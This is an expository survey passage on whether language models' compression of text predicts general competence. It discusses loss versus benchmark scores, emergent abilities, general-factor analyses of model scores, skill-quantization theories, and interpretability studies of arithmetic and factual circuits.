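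The text used to measure the loss could even reverse a comparison between models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. The RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to do so when it was measured on computer code. Small differences between studies also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in another's, which used questions with a different number of answer options.

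These results are consistent with the strong correlations above, because Huang and colleagues averaged several tests and chose models that could already do the tasks, which removes much of the irregularity. But the irregularity matters for the argument about general competence. If lower loss always meant more of a single ability, we would expect most tasks to improve smoothly, apart from test noise.

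Average loss can be a poor guide to task scores partly because it hides changes in the loss on individual tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, cutting its loss on those tokens from 4 bits to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.004 bits, and slightly better guesses about commas could lower it just as much. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the lost detail matters by training a small network to forecast a model's future scores on 66 tasks from its early scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. On eight of the ten best-known tests, a version of the network given only past scores also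 beat one given both past scores and average loss.

### Changing the data and holding them fixed

The studies so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) came closer to an experiment by training models from scratch and changing one ingredient at a time. They also included published models, for a total of over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and compared each checkpoint's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

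Changing a model's size, context length or training settings barely affected the relation between its loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers. Even the architecture mattered little. A Llama model and a Mamba model, which work quite differently, were trained on the same text and both reached a loss of 3.41 on general text. Their losses on the correct answers were 4.68 and 4.70. The match was less close on another training set, where the Mamba model had the higher loss on general text but the lower loss on the answers.

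Changing the training data greatly shifted the relation between compression and task performance. The table gives the results for three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on educational web pages | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 3.58 | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| C4 web pages | 3.58 | 3.29 | 4.78 |
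| The Pile, without copyrighted works | 3.41 | 3.32 | 4.68 |

The first two models compress general text equally well, but the first predicts the correct answers much better. The third compresses general text best but still predicts the answers worse than the first. Since the researchers changed only the training data, these results are evidence that training data cause differences in skill that average loss does not measure.

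With the data fixed, loss is a good guide to task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). The paper cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues for the correspondence and assumes it, without retesting it, in its own work on improving models cheaply. The correspondence doesn't prove that lower loss causes better answers, because researchers can't lower a model's loss directly. They have to change something else, such as the model's size or training time, and that change might improve skill by another route while also lowering the loss. The experiment also measured how probable a model found the correct answer, not whether the model chose it. One Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell along a smooth curve, but the model never chose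 correctly more often than chance.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The dispute about "emergent" abilities centres on this gap between a smoothly falling loss and a flat task score. Jason Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities generally appear this way, a small drop in loss could bring a large, unpredictable gain in competence.

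Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability to the tenth power.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token, in bits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
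| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Between the first two rows, the loss halves and the score rises by less than three points. Between the last two, the loss falls by much less, but the score rises by 55 points. The model itself improves steadily, as a metric that gives partial credit, such as the number of correct tokens, would show.

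In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, as we would expect when the training data are the same. On some tests, however, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers switched to smoother metrics. Lourie and colleagues also note that changing the metric removes some jumps but not others.

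The two sides are partly describing different things. Schaeffer shows that a flat score can conceal steady progress, and the Mamba model is a clear example. But a partly correct answer is little use to someone who needs a correct sum or a program that runs, so the jump in useful performance is real even when the underlying change is gradual. Loss can therefore improve smoothly while a practical skill appears late and quickly, which matters for predicting competence from compression. This pattern doesn't show whether the skill is a general procedure.

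### Compression inside the network

Compression can also be lossy, meaning that it discards some information, unlike the exact encoding of text discussed so far. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, which need not keep everything about the input. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compare this with an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out sounds that people can't hear.

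A model's *complexity* is an estimate of how much its representations reveal about the preceding text, and its *expressivity* is an estimate of how much they reveal about the text that follows. The ratio of expressivity to complexity measures how efficiently the model compresses internally. A ratio near 1 means that the model keeps little information about the input beyond what helps with prediction. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model first gained information about the following text and then, for most of its training, lost information about the input. The 1-billion-parameter version never reached the second phase.

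Across 47 models, this ratio correlated moderately (0.52) with the average score on six benchmarks, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranks. Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). Conklin and colleagues measured the ratio on ordinary web text, so their result complements the work of Huang and colleagues because it does not depend on text that resembles the tests.

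The kind of information a model keeps mattered more than how efficiently the model compresses it. The researchers also estimated how well the representations separate answers that people prefer from answers that they reject, and this measure correlated with scores at 0.76. It was also a significant predictor of instruction following, while internal compression was not. Post-training can increase the preference information with little change to complexity. These are again correlations among finished models, and the estimates depend on a sample of text and on a method that uses only short runs of words. Nobody has yet improved a model by pushing it towards the efficient ratio, though Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training.

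### When compression and competence come apart

Comparing individual models can test the argument more sharply than a correlation can. Among the models that Huang and colleagues tested, Falcon-40B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B compress Python about equally well, at 0.320 and 0.316 bits per character, but Falcon averages 20.7% on the coding tests and DeepSeek-Coder averages 32.0%. DeepSeek-Coder may have scored higher because it saw similar problems in training. The Llama models in the table above are a better test because we know what they trained on.

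The model with the best answers compresses general text no better than the C4 model, but it compresses educational pages much better, at 2.90 against 3.29, and the tests contain many school and exam questions. Compression can therefore still predict the scores if we measure it on text that resembles the tests. But if we have to choose the text this way, compression is no longer evidence of a skill that carries over from one domain to another.

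Longer pretraining can also improve compression but make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in pretraining. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change, so later adjustments do more damage. The result is compatible with the compression argument, which concerns the base model, because the base model kept improving. But the systems people use have all been fine-tuned, so how well a base model compresses is an incomplete guide to how well they perform.

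Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) found in *Information Capacity* that post-training makes models worse at compressing ordinary text but better as assistants. Their measure divides the space a model saves by the logarithm of the computation it uses. For Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the score fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training. The more elaborate recent methods, including reinforcement learning in several stages, lowered the score more than simple imitation did. The model may still have the structure it learned in pretraining. Training it to reply helpfully raises the probability it gives to helpful replies and lowers the probability it gives to the words of a random web page. Yuan and colleagues also cite evidence that pretraining loss continues to predict how well the finished assistant performs.

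People are generally competent despite being poor at predicting tokens. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to predict the next token of web text, and the volunteers did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Yet the same volunteers could surely plan a journey or learn a new card game better than that model could. This is consistent with the compression argument, which requires only that skill at predicting tokens be sufficient for general competence, not necessary. Predicting tokens is also an odd test of what people know, since they rarely practise it and find it hard to state exact probabilities. The result is again a stronger objection to the slogan that intelligence *is* compression, which implies that the small model is more intelligent than the volunteers.

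Programs written for the Hutter Prize, by contrast, compress text well but can do almost nothing else. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI agent was discussed earlier, founded the prize in 2006 because he believed that compressing human knowledge well requires intelligence. It pays for improvements in compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia, which has been one gigabyte long since 2020. Entrants must count the decompression program in the total size and stay within time and memory limits. The program that won in 2024 compressed the file to about 111 megabytes, or 0.89 bits per character, by combining the predictions of many small predictors, but it doesn't answer questions about the text.

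Part of the reply is that these programs learn from very little text. A gigabyte is less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text, and in a file that small, many of the easiest bits to save are in spelling, stock phrases and page formatting. Large language models also compress Wikipedia further if we leave out their own size, though they have usually trained on Wikipedia. On this view, the bits that require knowledge or reasoning are among the last to be saved, and the prize programs stop before they reach them. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that some skills appear late as loss falls. It also means that the argument depends on a very large and varied corpus as well as a low number of bits per character. The experiments with different training data suggest that much of a model's competence depends on the choice of corpus.

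## Do good scores on many tasks show one ability or many?

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. For example, models that correctly answer more medical genetics questions also tend to solve more algebra problems. One explanation is that all the scores depend on a single ability, which grows as models get better at compression. Another is that better models have learned more separate skills. Both would make scores rise together, so the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

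In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He attributed this to a general ability, which he called g, and psychologists have argued over the pattern ever since. Researchers now apply the statistical methods used to study it to language models, treating each model like a person who has taken a set of tests.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

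The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This sum is the first component. Its variance, divided by the number of tests, is the share of the total variance that it explains. If all K tests correlate with one another at the same value r, then

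share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in standardized scores. If the tests are unrelated, it still explains 20%, and more in a small sample, where some correlations arise by chance.

Factor analysis assumes instead that every score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

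The factor is a hidden quantity that the tests share, and a test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder of each test's variation comes from things specific to that test, such as odd wording. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. The factor's share is the average of the squared loadings. For the five tests that correlate at 0.5, the factor's share is 50% and the first component's is 60%, so figures from the two methods are not directly comparable. A factor is general if every test has a sizeable loading on it.

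Both methods describe how models differ from each other, not how good they are. A group of bad models would have a strong general factor if the slightly better ones were better at everything.

### How strong the factor is

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard after removing thousands of near-copies. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with a typical average of 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the gap, since nine of the 12 came from the MMLU exam collection and none involved spatial problems. Ilić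 and Gignac also expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

They call the result "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". In other work, Gignac had defined intelligence in terms of novel tasks and suggested that language models might show only achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training. The 2023 analysis leaves open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, because the tests do not separate unfamiliar problems from familiar ones.

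The result is much the same for a newer and broader set of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

### Has the factor weakened?

The strength of the factor may depend on the models' release dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for major models from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short Python programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. Krakauer then dropped the science test, which increased the sample to 22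 models, and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that developers had all taken the same approach, using larger networks and more data, and then began to specialize.

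But the 64% comes from only four models. Krakauer checked what chance could produce by shuffling the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four tests, the first component of the shuffled data reached 64% about one time in 20. It would do so more often with four models, so the last period's figure is consistent with no general factor or with one as strong as before. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more models, but still only eight and seven. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release and analysed them together, the first component never fell below 90%, and none of his shuffling tests supported a second factor.

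Tests that have become too easy could also cause a decline. Once most models score above 90% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so they will correlate weakly with anything else. We saw something similar in Huang and colleagues' data, where compression predicted rankings poorly among the largest models.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability off against another. After he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's remainders must add up to almost zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one on another. If the remainders are equally spread on every test, their average correlation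 has to be about −0.25 whether or not the abilities compete. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative, but they also changed between periods, and the first almost disappeared.

A weaker general factor would not mean weaker models. Between the second and third periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% while the first component's share fell.

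### Overlapping skills

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

A small version needs only four skills. Suppose all four are equally common, and having one makes a model no more or less likely to have any other. Each test uses three of the skills, and a model scores one point for each of those it has.

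| Test | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Factual recall | Following a layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics quiz | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shop accounts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Population table | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Glossary | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each test uses three skills, and any two tests share two of them, so every correlation is 2/3. The first principal component explains 75% of the variance. In factor analysis, a single factor explains 67% and reproduces the correlations perfectly. Yet no skill is common to all four tests. The general factor in this table is the number of skills a model has.

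These shares are close to the ones researchers have found in real models. A factor this strong is therefore no evidence against the idea that language models work as Thomson supposed, though the match doesn't show that they do. Krakauer similarly distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which the data support, from g as a cause of the scores, which needs separate evidence.

### Size, date and shared training

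In Thomson's account the skills are independent, but in language models they probably are not, because a developer with a larger computing budget can improve many of them at once. Two tests that share no skills would then still correlate across models.

Krakauer found that release date accounted for from 47% of the variation in scores on school arithmetic to 72% on graduate science. When he removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. He gives other reasons to expect scores to rise together: developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and they tune their models to the same tests because they know which benchmarks customers will look at.

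In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor also correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, with most of the gain below about 10 billion. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is a stand-in for size. This thesis uses scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%.

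The published results do not support the stronger claim. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve seems to have split the factor. The analysis also allows the new factors to correlate, so they may still have something in common. A simpler check in the same thesis is more persuasive. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but not all of it. The same is true of date. The rest could come from one ability, or from other differences between models that affect many skills, such as the quality of the training text.

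### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Kearns's main subject is construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on a mathematics benchmark should correlate with scores on other mathematics benchmarks (convergent validity), and more strongly than with scores on history or law tests (discriminant validity). If they correlate equally with scores on every test, they aren't evidence of mathematical ability in particular.

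In the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, math tests do not always correlate most strongly with other math tests. Scores on a set of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions correlate at 0.86 with scores on health questions, but at only 0.80 with scores on GSM8K, another math test. Format may matter more than subject in this case, because the first two sets are multiple-choice while GSM8K requires a worked answer. A high score on "mathematics" may therefore partly reflect skill at choosing among four options. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics section of MMLU. Short tests are noisy, but correcting for this with the published reliabilities raises the figure only to about 0.44.

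Such results could reflect a general ability that makes all the tests agree, but they could equally mean that the tests are too similar to tell abilities apart. Haznitrama and colleagues favor the second explanation for the single factor they found, and they adapted three tests from neuropsychology to look for differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. Raven's matrices require a model to complete an abstract pattern, a box-searching task requires it to avoid places it has already ruled out, and a card-sorting task has a hidden rule that changes without warning.

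Across ten models, the average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the standard benchmarks (0.09), though with at most ten models the true correlation could be quite different. The models did worse on pictures than on text in all three tests. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one picture version of the box-searching task, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. The search was the same, so much of the original shortfall came from difficulty reading the picture. The test was designed to isolate one ability but measured at least two, as Thomson would have expected.

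In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden ability. They define generality as a model's expected score over a wide range of tasks, and point out that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as an intelligence test, are not always the ones people prefer to use. This approach is sensible for choosing a product, but an average score measures only breadth, and it depends on how the evaluator chooses and weights the tasks.

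### Many skills, one smooth curve

Loss can fall smoothly with scale even when a network is learning many separate skills, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first. The smooth curve therefore does not by itself show that a model has a single ability that grows gradually with size.

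Suppose that we rank the skills by how often predictions use them, and that the skill at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. A prediction costs some extra bits if the model lacks the skill for it. After the model has learned the first n skills, its extra loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks. For large n, that sum shrinks in proportion to a power of n:

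L − E ∝ n^(−α)

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the size of the model, and the extra loss becomes the A/N^a term in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With their corrected exponent of about 0.35, a model with ten times as many skills has 45% of the extra loss. Learning a skill causes a sudden improvement in only a tiny fraction of predictions, so the total loss falls smoothly, but scores on a test that depends on one rare skill will jump. The theory therefore accounts for both the smooth loss curves and the abrupt abilities discussed earlier.

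*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to training sets that a model reads several times. Repeating the same text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills, so a larger network has little use for its extra capacity unless the data grow too. This would help explain why Videau and colleagues found that enlarging the model and the data together brings a larger gain than the sum of the gains from enlarging each alone.

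The direct evidence for separate skills is modest. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a language model by calculating how its weights would have to change to predict each token better. They grouped tokens that required similar changes and treated each group as one skill. The groups' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law, but the researchers call this finding tentative. A grouping method will also produce groups when the underlying skills are not separate.

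The theory also has trouble predicting the effect of more data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss should fall with the amount of data at an exponent of α/(1+α). An α of 0.35 gives 0.26, but the corrected fit to the Chinchilla experiments gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. Its alternative, in which a network starts learning one skill as it finishes another, predicts equal exponents for size and training time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses assumptions about the data to derive subtasks that follow a power law, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. All three theories treat skills as separate but differ on how a network learns them.

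The quantization model also implies that a general factor can appear without a single general ability. If every developer trains on similar text, every model learns skills in about the same order, so the number of skills a model has learned largely determines its score on every test. An analysis of the scores would then find one strong factor. If some developers began to train heavily on mathematics or code, the order would vary from model to model and the factor would weaken. Krakauer believes he has found this change.

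### What would tell them apart

Both accounts predict smooth loss curves and correlated scores, so an experiment to distinguish them has to change one thing and measure how far the effect spreads. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text, but give the second a tenth as many geometry problems. If skills are separate, the second model should learn geometry later and otherwise perform the same. If there is one ability, geometry practice should contribute to it, so the second model should also do worse in other subjects that use similar reasoning. Su and colleagues found that training on one source of text mostly helped with that source, which gives some support to separate skills, but their models were small.

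The order in which a model learns skills can also help distinguish one ability from many. On the quantization account, a model learns a hard skill that is common in the training text before an easy one that is rare, and a different corpus changes the order. If a single ability is growing, the model should learn easy tasks before hard ones, in much the same order whatever the corpus. To test this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how often a task occurs in the training text, and they don't have one for most benchmarks.

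Researchers have used reinforcement learning to run a more practical version of the same experiment, training a finished model on one subject and testing it on another. In Thomson's table, arithmetic lessons would raise three of the four scores and leave the glossary score unchanged. Someone who saw only those three scores could easily conclude that the model had become more intelligent.

Even strong evidence for separate skills wouldn't show how broad each skill is. Keeping track of which name refers to which thing could be one skill that a model uses in novels, contracts and computer programs, or three skills that produce similar behaviour. Scores can't show which is true, but researchers can look for shared mechanisms inside the network. The most frequently used skills are likely to be among the broadest, so on the quantization account a growing model would tend to acquire general skills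 early and specialized ones later.

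## Do models learn general procedures or many special cases?

A network could add numbers by applying one procedure to any pair, or by combining hundreds of narrow rules that each cover some pairs. To find out which, researchers trace how the network turns a particular input into an output. In the few tasks they have traced closely, they have found both kinds of mechanism, sometimes in the same model.

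### Tracing a computation

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then transforms the information at each token. A neuron's activation is a number measuring how strongly it responds to the current input. A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that performs most of the computation for one task.

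Later layers might not use a neuron even if its activation rises whenever the answer is even, so researchers test whether a component is part of a circuit by altering it and measuring the effect. In ablation, they switch a component off or fix it at its average value. In activation patching, they replace its activation with one from a different input. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of saving a model's activations on "21 + 17 =" and inserting them, one component at a time, while the model processes "226 − 68 =". If an insertion makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, that component carries information that affects the answer.

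### An algorithm for clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order. It eventually used trigonometry to answer nearly every unseen pair correctly.

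The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number moves it exactly k full turns around the circle, so 150 and 37 land on the same angle, and the network doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately.

1. The input weights turn a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
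3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up these cosines for five frequencies and gives the highest probability to the answer with the largest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the next-best answer. The table compares the correct answer to 100 + 50 with one wrong answer, 45, at the five frequencies the network used.

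| Frequency k | Cosine for 37 (correct) | Cosine for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | 1.395 |

Frequency 14 alone barely distinguishes the two answers, but the total distinguishes them clearly. The table weights the frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives the last two about 50% more weight. Ablation confirmed the account. When Nanda and colleagues erased everything except these frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, so the erased parts had only been adding noise. When they instead removed these frequencies from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

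This procedure is general in the sense that it covers every pair, including the thousands not in the training set. It is also very narrow, since it only adds modulo 113.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

The network did not learn this procedure straight away. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

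Knowing the five frequencies let Nanda and colleagues follow what happened in between. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorized, and removing the frequencies from its output did no harm. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, which means it was coming to rely on the trigonometric procedure for those pairs. The training and test losses stayed flat during this period. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed the memorized answers. An ability can therefore seem to emerge suddenly when it is the result of a gradual change that was not visible in either loss.

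The network switched from memorized answers to the trigonometric circuit because of weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks every weight a little. Both methods answer the training pairs correctly, so accuracy on those pairs doesn't favor either one. But the circuit needs smaller weights, so it gradually displaces the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the network never generalized. This resembles Rissanen's principle of choosing the model that fits the data with the shortest description, although the size of the weights is only a rough substitute for description length in bits.

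### Two steps in a commercial model

Circuits in large models are much harder to read, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by building a replacement for its neurons out of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace which features made which others more active on a given prompt.

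One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, and the features for "capital" activated a group that favors naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group made "Austin" a more likely output. The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

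The researchers then altered the original model to check the route. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce. The second step evidently looks up the capital of whatever state the first step supplies, as a general procedure should. But for some places that are not U.S. states, the researchers had to insert the features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit the circuit less naturally, so it may be partly specialized for states.

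The same method found signs of planning in rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems examined, features for a possible rhyme word, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model began the line that would end with it. There is also evidence that languages share circuits, and Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that one prompt used similar circuits in three languages.

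Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample of the successes. Their work therefore shows that a commercial language model contains some reusable procedures, but not how much of its behavior depends on them.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, do ordinary arithmetic, and found a mechanism messier than a single algorithm. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and analyzed those the models answered correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the circuit's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four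 operations.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even or fell in a certain interval. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

Several imprecise rules can together produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, the rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second rule favors answers ending in 8 when the two numbers end in 6 and 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. If a third rule covers first numbers from 220 to 230 and second numbers from 65 to 75, the result must lie between 145 and 165, so only 158 remains. In the real model, the rules add to the candidates' scores instead of eliminating candidates, and the model outputs the candidate with the highest total.

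Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their ablation experiments support the description. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points from a baseline of 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems that fit the rule because other rules also supported each answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem.

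These rules are more than a list of memorized sums. There are about half a million additions of whole numbers with results up to 1,000, and a few thousand neurons cover most of the ones the model can do. In terms of the four-step argument, the model has captured structure in the data. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results between 1,150 and 1,180, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation served only that operation.

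Llama differs from the clock network in degree. Each of the clock network's five frequencies also gives only partial information about the answer, and the network adds this information together to get the result. But every frequency applies to every pair of numbers, while most of Llama's rules apply only to some pairs. An earlier study found trigonometric features in pretrained models doing addition, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of the mixture.

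They also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, to see whether the rules were a stage on the way to an algorithm. The earliest version that could do arithmetic already relied mostly on the rules, and later versions gradually added more. Unlike in the clock network, no other mechanism took over. This fits the quantization model, in which a network acquires skills piece by piece.

The finding may depend on how these models tokenize numbers. Llama 3 treats 226 as a single token, so it can't use the schoolbook method of calculating digit by digit, and the researchers acknowledge that models with one token per digit might behave differently. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps.

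### When the training data no longer fit

A model with enough capacity can store its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training small transformers on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. Because the tokens had no pattern to learn, a model could compress them only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised this limit only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83.

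The figure varies with the material and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits in its own small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which studies small sets of weights added to a finished model, reports 2.00 bits per added parameter in one case and treats its results as lower bounds.

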